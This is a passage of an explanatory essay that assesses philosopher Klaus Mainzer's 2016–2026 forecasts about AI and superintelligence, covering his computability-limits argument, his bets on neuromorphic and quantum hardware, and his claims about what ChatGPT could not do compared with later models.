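# Klaus Mainzer's forecasts on AI and machine takeover, 2016 to 2026

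## The 2016 book and what it predicted

Klaus Mainzer (born 1947) is a German philosopher of science who works on complex systems and artificial intelligence (AI). He studied mathematics, physics and philosophy, took his doctorate in 1973 and qualified as a professor at the University of Münster in 1979 with a thesis on space, geometry and the continuum. After some years at Konstanz, he held a chair in Augsburg from 1988 to 2008 and was founding director of an institute for interdisciplinary computer science there. He then moved to the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where he has been emeritus since 2016. A profile in the journal *Informatologia*, *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Klaus Mainzer, president of European Academy of Sciences and Arts* (2021), traces his reputation to research on systems that organise themselves, from cells to brains, and on how far algorithms can reproduce mathematical proofs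 and therefore human thinking. The European Academy of Sciences and Arts elected him president in November 2020.

In 2016 Springer published Mainzer's *Künstliche Intelligenz – Wann übernehmen die Maschinen?* ("Artificial Intelligence – When do machines take over?"), a short introduction for general readers. Its ten chapters start with automated logic and expert systems, go on to neural networks and robots, and end with superintelligence. The enlarged second edition came out as an e-book in December 2018 and in print in January 2019. It added a section on quantum computing and two chapters, one on AI safety and one on responsibility. Springer published the English translation of that edition, *Artificial intelligence*, in October 2019, with a 2020 copyright date. Tsinghua University Press published a Chinese translation in 2022, and TUM's *Books*, the university's list of his works, dates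 the third German edition to 2026.

The question in the title involves two ideas, the singularity and superintelligence. The singularity is a supposed point after which machines improve themselves and outrun human intelligence. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom's *Superintelligenz*, the German edition of a book much discussed when Mainzer was writing, compared people facing such a machine to gorillas today, whose future depends on us. Someone can expect machines to reach that level of ability and still doubt that there will be a moment of singularity.

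### A definition with degrees

Mainzer (2016), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, begins by criticizing the traditional view of AI as the simulation of intelligent human thinking and acting. He objects that nobody has defined "intelligent human thinking" and that this view makes people the yardstick, although evolution has produced many organisms with differing degrees of intelligence. Following Einstein, who said that time is what a clock measures, he argues that intelligence should also depend on measurable properties of a system. Under his working definition, a system is intelligent if it can solve problems by itself and efficiently. How intelligent it is depends on how autonomous it is, how complex the problem is and how efficient its method is.

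Mainzer's own example is the driverless car, whose degree of intelligence depends on its ability to reach a given destination by itself and efficiently. He wrote that vehicles with varying degrees of autonomy already existed and that engineers had defined these degrees exactly. The usual engineering scale runs from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may look away under set conditions but must take back control when prompted. A level 4 car needs no human driver within a given area or on a given type of road, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere. In Mainzer's sense, a car is more intelligent at each higher level, and no level marks the point at which it starts to be intelligent.

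By the same reasoning, Mainzer counts factories, power grids and animal swarms as intelligent to some degree. Nor does intelligence in this sense require consciousness. He points out that technology had long surpassed people in single abilities, such as data processing speed and memory capacity, without anything like human consciousness. He compares this to flight, which engineers achieved once they understood aerodynamics, before going on to build jets, a solution that evolution never produced.

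On this view, machines "take over" one function at a time. The first sentence of the foreword describes AI as something that has long dominated our lives without many people being aware of it. The evidence that follows is modest: talking phones, self-steering drones, and traffic and energy systems that run their own logistics. The "when" in the title therefore refers to a process that had begun well before 2016, not to a particular year.

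The definition has two weaknesses as a basis for forecasts. First, Mainzer gives no rule for weighing its three quantities, autonomy, complexity and efficiency. A system that is ahead on all three is plainly more intelligent. But if a chess program is far more efficient than a person at one task and helpless at every other, the definition doesn't settle which is more intelligent, and most comparisons between machines and people in 2016 were of that kind. Second, even if intelligence comes in degrees, machines may not move through them slowly. Believers in a singularity could accept the definition and still argue that a machine able to improve itself would pass through the upper degrees in months.

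### The singularity without a date

Mainzer gives no date of his own in the 2016 introduction. He reports that people in the strongholds of American computing, such as Silicon Valley, believe they can predict when AI will replace human beings. The English translation mentions Silicon Valley's belief in a singularity but omits the idea that its date can be predicted.

Mainzer names nobody, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known case. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, summarizes his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil predicts a singularity in about 2045. He extrapolates the price of hardware, so that a thousand dollars buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s, and combines this with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. Mainzer accepted the hardware trend, and his foreword cites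 Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But he rejected the inference from it, writing that a superintelligence would still be subject to the laws of logic, mathematics and physics.

Mainzer was less reserved in an article that appeared as the book came out. For *Computer, klüger als der Mensch?*, in the January issue of the magazine *Psychologie Heute*, Lenzen (2016) asked several researchers whether machines would one day be cleverer than people. Helge Ritter, a professor of neuroinformatics at Bielefeld, called the idea of machines making themselves independent a fantasy for the time being, though he did not rule it out. He remarked that a fly accidentally shut in his laboratory would be the most complex creature in the room. Yet he firmly expected machines to become more intelligent than us, and compared the belief that evolution ends with human beings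 to the medieval belief that we are the centre of the world. Lenzen writes that Mainzer shares this assessment and quotes one sentence from him: "I think everyone who knows the technology comes to this conclusion."

That sentence is Mainzer's boldest recorded forecast from 2016, but only the agreement is in his own words. The forecast itself is Ritter's, as paraphrased by the journalist. "This assessment" most naturally refers to the expectation that machines will surpass us, but it could refer to the more cautious idea that evolution need not stop at us. Neither man gave a year. The sentence also does not fit easily with the working definition, under which machines were already ahead in some abilities and "more intelligent than people" has no single meaning. The fairest reading is that he expected machines to overtake people across most abilities at some unstated time.

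### How to score the statements

Mainzer made several kinds of statements about AI, and the same events count differently as evidence for or against each kind. The table gives the rule for judging each, with examples from 2016.

| Kind of statement | Example | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | Kurzweil's singularity in about 2045; Mainzer's introduction has none | Right or wrong once the year has passed |
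| Undated forecast | Machines will become more intelligent than people | Events can confirm it, but waiting cannot refute it, so it earns less credit |
| Claim of impossibility | No supercomputer, however fast, changes the logical and mathematical foundations | One counterexample refutes it; a proof supports it only as far as the proof reaches |
| Description of the present | AI has long dominated our lives | Compare it with the state of things in the year of writing |
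| Recommendation | AI must prove itself as a service to society | Neither true nor false; one can ask whether anyone followed it |

Descriptions are the easiest statements to mistake for forecasts. Mainzer told Lenzen that he had once hoped for equations to predict what people will do, and that algorithms now recognised patterns of behaviour in masses of data without equations. He was describing 2016, although the remark sounds like a prophecy about machine power. The book's opening is also a description that could be mistaken for a forecast.

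### The opening scene

The introduction begins with a business traveller describing his morning. Susanne, a friendly voice in his phone, asks how he slept and reminds him of an appointment in Frankfurt and of the exercise his doctor prescribed. His watch shows his blood pressure and blood values. He tells his car the destination and reads the newspaper over coffee while it drives onto the Autobahn, steers round a construction vehicle and later parks itself. On the way, Susanne compiles market profiles of his firm's products. The firm's semiconductor plant runs largely automatically and adapts to special orders that customers place online. Before a trip to Tokyo, he plans to ask his Japanese partner not to put him in a robot hotel again.

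Mainzer comments that the technologies in this scene are "technically feasible today" and not science fiction. He kept both the scene and the word "today" in the 2019 edition. "Feasible" can mean either that engineers have shown a technology working under supervision or that customers can rely on it. Most of the technologies in the scene were feasible in the first sense in 2016, but they differed a good deal in how reliable they were for customers.

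The robot hotel was a real one, the Henn na Hotel, which had opened at a theme park near Nagasaki in July 2015, two months before the date on Mainzer's foreword. A robot in the form of a woman staffed the reception desk. The narrator is willing to pay extra for human service, and the hotel itself later came to rely less on robots. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2019 that the hotel had got rid of more than half of its 243 robots, many of which had made work for the staff.

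The description of the factory was also accurate. Around 2015, Siemens estimated that machines and computers handled about 75 per cent of the production chain on their own at its Amberg plant, which makes industrial controllers in about a thousand variants. Semiconductor plants were among the most automated factories in the world. Whether such a plant "organises itself" depends on how much of the planning one credits to the software, but it counts as intelligent under the working definition. This part of the scene is still accurate in 2026.

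Any smartphone in 2016 could have handled Susanne's reminders, but not her conversation or her market analysis on spoken request. Lenzen reports that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had greatly improved speech recognition in assistants such as Siri, Cortana and Google Now. Lenzen also describes systems that answer questions instead of returning lists of search results as something for the future, and mentions that computers still had great trouble with wordplay and humour. By late 2026, technology has surpassed this item more clearly than any other. General-purpose language models hold an open conversation and can search a firm's data and write up the analysis, which is more than Mainzer had Susanne do.

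The narrator's watch, which reads blood pressure and blood values, was well ahead of the watches of 2016, which measured the pulse. A wristwatch that takes blood pressure with an inflatable cuff in its strap, made by the Japanese company Omron, went on sale in the United States around the beginning of 2019. Blood values proved harder to measure. Some watches could display glucose readings from a separate sensor under the skin by 2015, but the US Food and Drug Administration warned in February 2024 that it had not authorised any smartwatch or ring that measures glucose by itself.

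The forecast about the car is the hardest to score, because the demonstration came early and the product late. In the spring of 2015 the supplier Delphi sent a converted Audi from San Francisco to New York, about 3,400 miles, and the car drove itself for 99 per cent of the way. That supports "technically feasible", except that an engineer was at the wheel for the remaining one per cent, and a man reading his newspaper could not take over when needed. Driverless parking came sooner than the motorway driving. In November 2022 the German motor transport authority approved a system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz that parks cars with nobody in them, for use in one garage at Stuttgart airport.

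The same authority first approved a level 3 system for the Autobahn in December 2021, again from Mercedes-Benz. It worked only up to 60 kilometres an hour, so in practice only in traffic jams. In December 2024 the limit rose to 95 kilometres an hour, but only in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle. The narrator's car passes obstacles and makes better progress than the stressed drivers around it, so nine years after Mainzer wrote the scene, it was still ahead of what a German buyer could get. Complete motorway drives with nobody at the wheel became available to the paying public in November 2025, when the American company Waymo opened freeway trips to passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco area. Those passengers can read the newspaper all the way, but they are riding in Waymo's taxis, not their own cars.

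## The argument that logic and computability limit any superintelligence

Mainzer argues that logic and mathematics would bind even a superintelligence, whatever engineers manage to build. The claim rests on what he calls an essential insight of the book, that human intelligence proved the logical and mathematical foundations and faster computers do not change them. This argument is more general than his descriptions of cars and watches, and he kept it in the 2019 edition.

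Mainzer concludes that we need basic research across disciplines so that the algorithms do not get out of hand, not that the limits keep people safe. He made a similar point to Lenzen in 2016, saying that people should not undervalue their own judgement, because they reached precise insights into mathematical problems long before there were computers.

### From the Turing machine to P and NP

In *Grenzen der KI* ("Limits of AI"), Mainzer (2025) starts his explanation of the theory with the machine that Alan Turing defined in 1936. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares and a head that reads, prints and erases symbols according to a finite list of simple instructions. The tape serves as memory and the head as processor, and the machine needs only the symbols 0 and 1. According to a thesis named after the logician Alonzo Church, such a machine can carry out every digital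 algorithm. Turing also described a universal machine, which can imitate all the others. A proof about Turing machines therefore applies to both phones and supercomputers.

Leibniz believed that every mathematical problem was decidable in principle, and David Hilbert still believed this in the early twentieth century. A counterexample is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Running the program is not enough, because a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day.

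To prove this, suppose that a program H always gives the right answer. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs for ever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer. H is therefore wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right, so H cannot exist.

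Mainzer's argument is slightly different and uses a real number that no program can compute. He numbers all programs and defines an endless decimal whose nth digit differs from the nth digit that program n prints, or is 1 if program n never prints that many digits. No program prints this decimal, since it differs from the output of each in at least one place. Yet a general test for halting would make it computable, because one could test whether each program n ever prints its nth digit and run those that do. So no such test exists.

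Trogemann (2025) states that no algorithm can decide for all other algorithms whether they end, though the answer is easy for many particular programs. Mainzer gives the example of resolution, an automatic proof method from early AI that tries to prove a formula by looking for a contradiction in its opposite. The search always finishes in propositional logic, which only combines whole statements with words such as "and" and "not". In predicate logic, which adds "all" and "some", it is certain to finish only in parts of the system.

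Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 follows from the unsolvability of the halting problem. If a formal system contained a proof of every mathematical truth and of no falsehood, it would contain, for each program, a proof either that the program stops or that it never does. A computer could then solve the halting problem by going through all possible proofs in order of length until it found one of the two. Therefore, any sound system that is rich enough to describe programs and whose proofs a machine can check leaves some truths unproved, including some of the form "this program never stops".

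Both theorems apply even to a computer with unlimited time. To describe what is feasible in limited time, computer scientists sort problems into classes. Mainzer's chapter names these classes but does not work through them. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. Suppose a firm wants to load parcels into two vans so that both carry exactly the same weight. Checking a proposed loading takes one addition per parcel. But each parcel can go into either van, so n parcels allow 2ⁿ loadings. A computer that tests a billion loadings a second needs up to about a second for 30 parcels, 37 years for 60, and 40 trillion years for 100. A computer a thousand times faster can manage only ten more parcels in the same time.

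The example supports Mainzer's remark about supercomputers, but only for a machine that tries every loading. Most computer scientists believe that no cleverer method is always fast (the conjecture P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. The limit that matters most in practice is therefore still a conjecture, unlike the halting problem and incompleteness, which are proven limits.

### What the limits leave open

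The same limits apply to people as to computers. No mathematician has a general method for telling whether programs stop. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that mathematicians' minds are more than machines because they can see the truth of statements that a given formal system cannot prove. But to see that truth they must know that the system is free of contradictions, and people can be wrong about that when the system is complicated.

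Systems with the same theoretical limits can still have different abilities. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on complexity theory and the risks of AI, gives the example of an ant that could perhaps understand human civilization if it had billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks, but no such ant will ever exist. Turing's machine has unlimited tape and time, but real thinkers do not, and they can differ enormously in speed, memory and method.

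The essay also reconstructs the argument that computational hardness will keep AI weak. According to this argument, most important tasks are NP-hard, so even the best machine will solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals and gain only slightly from doing so. But a class such as NP describes exact solutions in the worst case, as inputs grow without limit. If the parcels weigh whole kilograms up to 100, 60 of them weigh at most 6,000 kilograms, and a program only has to track which totals it can reach. That takes about 360,000 steps rather than a billion billion.

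The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, researchers have nevertheless solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474 per cent of the optimum. Chess and Go are also hard in theory when the board can be any size. In March 2016, the year Mainzer's book appeared, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, without solving the game.

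The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that, to defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect rules of thumb that were better than the ones people got from evolution. They would not have to solve every NP problem quickly.

Complexity is a better argument against a sudden singularity. The writer Ramez Naam, whom the essay criticizes, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is 70 per cent of the AI's own intelligence, so self-improvement would die out. The arithmetic is correct, but the square is a guess, and the calculation leaves out growth in computing power. Naam's example of a hard problem was protein folding, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since predicted protein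 structures accurately enough for biologists to use, without simulating the physics exactly. His argument gives a reason to expect slower self-improvement, but it does not establish a ceiling near the human level.

Mainzer's argument succeeds as a refutation of unlimited intelligence. No machine will answer every mathematical question or foresee what every program will do. Even a machine that designs its own successors could have no general method for checking how every conceivable successor would behave, though it could choose one that it was able to check. But a machine could surpass people without contradicting any theorem, and Mainzer himself expected machines to do so. Nothing that happened up to December 2026 counts against his claim of impossibility, but the claim has little bearing on the question in his title.

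Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They hold that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and central nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer. Mainzer, who studies such systems himself, does not go that far. His comparison with flight also exposes the weak step in their argument, because a machine may reach human ability without being a model of a brain.

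### Past the digital limit

Mainzer does not regard Turing computability as the final limit on what machines can compute. He argues that digital computers work with separate symbols, whereas pressure, heat and many other quantities vary continuously. He cites a 1948 lecture in which the mathematician John von Neumann said that digital computers could at best approximate the analogue world and never capture all of it. He also cites Penrose's point that a machine receiving two endless decimals digit by digit can never confirm that they are equal, because the next digit may differ. An analogue computer would represent such a number as a single physical quantity.

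Mainzer's main evidence comes from three results about neural networks, in which numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. In 1956 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that simple networks with whole-number weights can recognize only what a finite automaton can. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, so it can tell whether a string contains an even number of ones, but not whether brackets nested to any depth match up. Networks with feedback and fractional weights are as powerful as Turing machines, because the digits of a fraction can store the contents of a tape. With arbitrary real numbers as weights, these networks can do more than Turing machines, as Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1994. These networks match Turing machines that can consult an "oracle", a source of answers that the machine cannot work out for itself.

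The theorem of Siegelmann and Sontag is correct, but nobody can build the network it describes. The network's extra power comes from its weights. One weight could be a decimal whose digits record whether each program stops, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the network would solve the halting problem by reading the right digit. But someone would have to set that weight, and no computer can calculate its digits. Even if nature supplied it, reading the hundredth digit would take a precision of one part in 10¹⁰⁰, while the best atomic clocks are precise to about 18 digits. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen also proved in 1998 that arbitrarily small amounts of analogue noise reduce such networks to the power of finite automata.

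Mainzer also contrasts Gödel with the logician Alfred Tarski, who proved that questions about the real numbers are decidable if they involve only addition, multiplication and order. His result does not favour analogue hardware either, because his procedure is an ordinary algorithm that a digital computer can run.

Mainzer's practical example is medical imaging, where a computer must reconstruct an organ from a scanner's measurements. He thinks analogue machine learning has considerably more potential here. A proof that no digital method can solve every such problem to any desired accuracy would not rule out digital methods that give doctors usable pictures, as digital scanners do every day. Mainzer grants that approximations often suffice in practice, and that from the 1970s digital computers were faster and more effective for such purposes than analogue ones.

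TUM's description of Mainzer's 2025 book, *Artificial Intelligence of Neuromorphic Systems*, places quantum computing "beyond the limits of digital Turing computability". If that means computing things that no Turing machine can, it is wrong. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer with n qubits by keeping track of 2ⁿ numbers. The simulation is slow, since 50 qubits require about a million billion numbers. But because it is possible, quantum computers can't solve the halting problem either. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, reach the same conclusion from physics. A finite space can hold only a limited amount of information, and a measurement gives access to only part of what a quantum state contains.

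Mainzer's other claim, in the abstract of his 2025 chapter, is about speed. He writes that one can prove that quantum mechanics makes some problems solvable in polynomial time that classical machines cannot solve in polynomial time. Only the quantum part of this claim has been proved. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that splits large numbers into their prime factors in polynomial time, far faster than any classical method then known, but nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, since factoring belongs to NP. For searches like the one with the parcels, the best general quantum method takes roughly the square root of the number of attempts. That reduces 2¹⁰⁰ loadings to about 2⁵⁰ steps, but 200 parcels would still require about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

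This part of Mainzer's programme is also in tension with his thesis. If new hardware could get past the Turing limits, those limits would not bind a superintelligence that ran on it. His thesis would then hold only in a weaker form, with higher limits, because a machine with an oracle for the halting problem still could not decide whether machines of its own kind halt.

### The bet on new hardware

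Despite these objections, brain-like or quantum machines could still be useful for their speed or energy savings, and Mainzer has backed both kinds of machine for a decade. Hanel (2016), in *Artificial intelligence and neurorobotics*, reports that Mainzer considered it possible that the crucial leap towards superintelligence would come with a "neuromorphic computer", one that combines technical efficiency with the advantages of evolution. His reason was that simulating the brain's processes on ordinary computers takes a great deal of energy, whereas the brain learns by adding connections in a way that saves energy. According to Lenzen, a brain needs only 20 watts, while a supercomputer uses as much electricity as a small town.

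So far the leap has come from the language models that transformed AI after 2016. They are neural networks, so they owe something to the brain, but they train and run on digital chips, mostly graphics processors and similar accelerators. Their makers made them more capable by using more chips and electricity. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI began training models in Memphis on 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors. At 700 watts each, the processors alone can draw 70 megawatts, the power used by 3.5 million human brains.

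Intel presented Hala Point in April 2024 as the largest neuromorphic machine, with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, compared with about 86 billion neurons in the human brain. At its maximum power of 2,600 watts, it draws roughly ten thousand times as much power per neuron as the brain, although Intel says it can run its neurons 20 times faster than the brain does. Hala Point is a research machine, and no leading AI model of 2026 depends on hardware like it. Mainzer only called the leap possible and gave no date, so the forecast is not false, but AI has progressed for ten years without it.

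Mainzer's forecast about quantum technology and AI has done no better. His *Quantencomputer* (2020) said the two were growing together. It also described general-purpose quantum computers as the tip of an iceberg that included secure communication by fibre and satellite. The description of communication was fair, since China had opened a quantum-encrypted line between Beijing and Shanghai in 2017. Quantum computers have also improved. Google's Willow chip of December 2024 had 105 qubits and showed that errors can fall as engineers combine more qubits. But in May 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number, a common size in encryption, would take just under a million qubits running for less than a week. No one has shown a practical quantum advantage in training a leading language model.

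Grabowska and Gunia go further and see no clear path from quantum technology to superintelligence. Their main argument sets too high a standard, because a machine could outthink people without computing the uncomputable, and faster hardware could help it do so. They make a stronger, more modest point that there is no evidence general intelligence depends on quantum effects. AI's progress on ordinary chips since they wrote supports this point.

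According to TUM's summary of the 2026 edition of *Künstliche Intelligenz*, AI is beginning to simulate the energy efficiency of the brain and to link up with quantum computing. That fairly describes laboratory research, but not yet the AI that people use. *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and Emerging Technologies*, also dated 2026, recommends a hybrid of digital and analogue technologies, chosen for efficiency and sustainability. This recommendation addresses a real problem, since the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030.

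## What he said ChatGPT could not do, and what later systems did

Mainzer's main account of language models is a few pages on ChatGPT in his chapter *Grenzen der KI*. Kohlhammer published the chapter in 2025, but Rathgeber, Maier and Lesch write in the volume's *Vorwort* that the contributions go back to a conference in Munich from 29 to 31 March 2023. Mainzer writes that ChatGPT won millions of users within days of its launch on 30 November 2022. His passages describe ChatGPT in its first four months and mention no later model, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the conference.

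He gave a lecture on 5 May 2023. According to the abstract in TUM Emeriti of Excellence's *Vortrag "Artificial Intelligence"* (2023), he was to discuss AI's potential and how AI differs from human creativity in art, literature and science.

### A machine that recombines

Mainzer described ChatGPT as an application of statistical learning. Its developers trained it on news, books, online forums and other material, and it reproduces the patterns it finds there using the same methods that recognize faces in images. Algorithms then compare the results with example texts and improve them step by step. He thought this went somewhat beyond the old expert systems, which had a specialist's rules but none of a person's background knowledge. He put ChatGPT's best essays at the level of an average university seminar paper. He also concluded that much of culture and journalism consists of recombined patterns,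 and that both will have to become more demanding if machines are not to replace them.

The account is right about the statistics but misleading about storage. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts billions of weights so that the tokens that come next in the training texts become more probable. The finished model contains these weights, not a library of texts, though it can reproduce passages that occurred often. Experiments can test whether the weights hold only turns of phrase or also procedures, such as a way of adding numbers. To improve ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI had human raters rank alternative answers and trained the model to produce the preferred kind more often, rather than relying mainly on comparisons with example texts.

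Mainzer then makes several testable claims about ChatGPT. He says it cannot do the simplest mathematics. It may reproduce the definition of a prime number, but it cannot decide whether a given number is prime. He also says it cannot think logically or causally. In his view, it cannot write programs and only imitates and recombines stored fragments by guessing, though at an astonishingly high level. He adds that it passes the Turing test in many fields, meaning people cannot tell its answers from a person's.

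| Claim | ChatGPT up to spring 2023 | Systems of 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot decide whether a number is prime | Right for the free version, wrong for GPT-4 | Wrong |
| It does not reason logically | Partly right | Wrong |
| It does not reason causally | Largely right where it must work out causes for itself | Open |
| It does not write programs | Wrong for short programs, nearly right for hard new problems | Wrong |
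| It passes the Turing test in many fields | Too generous | Right for short chats, with suitable instructions |

The chapter's only source for its claims about mathematics and logic is a 2022 book by Mainzer and the logician Reinhard Kahle. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of that year, so Mainzer almost certainly based the claims on the theory of statistical learning and not on tests of ChatGPT. The book's preface is more careful than the chapter. In it, Mainzer and Kahle note that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, and that neural networks later overcame many of the limits he described. They therefore advise caution about categorical limits, which can only apply to particular systems at a provisional stage of development. They doubt that AI could ever find solutions the way mathematicians do, but do not rule it out.

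### Is 221 a prime number?

If 221 is not prime, it must have a factor between 2 and 14, because two larger factors would multiply to at least 15 × 15 = 225. It is therefore enough to try the primes up to 14. 221 is not divisible by 2 because it is odd, by 3 because its digits add up to 5, or by 5 because it does not end in 0 or 5. Dividing it by 7 leaves a remainder of 4, and dividing it by 11 leaves 1. But 13 × 17 = 221, so 221 is not prime.

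A chatbot that must answer in one word can base its answer on little but the number's appearance, and 221 looks prime. If the model writes out the divisions first, each result becomes part of the text from which it computes the next token, so it only has to do one small division at a time. An error in dividing by 13 would still make the answer wrong. A model with access to a computer can write and run a short program that tries every divisor from 2 to 14. The computer does the arithmetic reliably, so the model only has to set up the right test.

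In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tried the first two methods on 1,000 numbers. Half were prime, so giving the same answer every time would score 50 per cent. In March 2023, the month of the Munich conference, GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, scored 49.6 per cent even when told to work step by step. It tended to write "No" first and do the divisions afterwards. For 17,077, its working correctly showed that the number was prime, but it had already answered "No".

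GPT-4 scored 59.6 per cent when it gave only the answer and 84.0 per cent when it wrote out its steps. It still made mistakes, such as finding a remainder when it divided 4,323 by 3, which gives exactly 1,441. Mainzer's claim was accurate for the version of ChatGPT that most people used, though subscribers already had a version for which it was wrong.

By June GPT-3.5 had risen to 76.2 per cent and GPT-4 had fallen to 51.1. Chen and colleagues found that the new GPT-4 no longer wrote out its steps and classified almost every number as composite. This supports Mainzer in one respect, because without the steps GPT-4 did little better than chance.

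The ability to run code removed most of the difficulty. On 23 March 2023, six days before the conference, OpenAI announced that a small group of users could let ChatGPT run Python programs. Subscribers in general got this feature in July. Under Mainzer's working definition, a system that writes and runs its own test still counts as intelligent, even if one objects that the computer tests the number rather than ChatGPT.

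### Training on answers that a program can check

Tools made arithmetic reliable, but later models could prove theorems mainly because of a change in training. From 2024 developers increasingly trained models on problems whose results a program can check, such as a number that must match the solution, code that must pass tests, or a proof that a proof assistant must accept. The model makes many attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. In this way the model can learn habits such as checking a result or abandoning a dead end. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this kind of training alone had raised the score of its R1-Zero model from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on a demanding American school mathematics competition.

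The newer training undercuts Mainzer's reasoning as well as his examples. He inferred what chatbots could not do from the fact that they learn the statistics of texts, but the newer training rewards correct answers regardless of how closely they resemble existing text.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had earned full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, as AFP (2026) reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Results on open research problems are better evidence, since nobody had the solutions. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The newsletter writer thezvi wrote in *AI #170* that Anthropic's model Mythos could also solve the problem, sometimes with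 the same argument and sometimes with a different one.

The proof of VP ≠ VNP followed in November. Leslie Valiant proposed the conjecture in 1979 as an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A shortcut makes the determinant easy to compute for larger tables. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any power of n, the number of rows.

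Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released another later the same day. Anthropic's model proved that at least exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) operations are needed, for some constant c > 0. No power of n is enough, because nᵏ equals exp(k·log n) and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of log n. OpenAI's bound has the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3. An earlier AI result, which Aaronson had picked as his favourite in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, gave a bound of only about n² log log n, barely more than the number of entries in the table.

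*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Claude found Anthropic's proof and also wrote the paper. It cites the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur, who thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. In *VP ≠ VNP*, Lance Fortnow (2026) called the result the most important of the year so far in computational complexity. As recently as September 2025, Aaronson wrote that GPT-5 could help a researcher who was stuck but almost certainly could not write the whole paper (quoted in Willison, 2025).

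In a weak sense, such proofs are recombinations of stored fragments, because every proof combines known rules and earlier theorems. If they were recombinations in a stronger sense, an expert should find the fragments familiar. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding approximate solutions. She had worked on the conjecture for many years. She described the code at the centre of the proof as completely new, "some alien craziness", though she found the paper horribly written and its citations often irrelevant.

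Mainzer's claim about programming has the same ambiguity, because he grants that ChatGPT's "imitations" are astonishingly good. In acatech's *Generative AI and ChatGPT*, Johannes Hoffart takes the opposite view, that ChatGPT does understand program code. New problems are the best test of which view is right. In its GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI said that GPT-3.5 scored 48.1 per cent and GPT-4 67 per cent on short programming tasks that its researchers had written by hand to keep the solutions out of the training data. Yet GPT-4 ranked below the fifth percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It could write simple programs that worked, which contradicts Mainzer, but it mostly failed where a problem needed a new idea. By September 2025 an OpenAI system had solved all 12 problems at the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11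 (The Decoder, 2025, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*).

Mainzer's description still fits some of what AI does in research. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The models may have fallen short partly because these tasks lack the automatic marking that made the progress in mathematics and programming possible. But meeting a professional researcher's standard is far harder than doing the simple sums that Mainzer had in mind.

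### The Turing test

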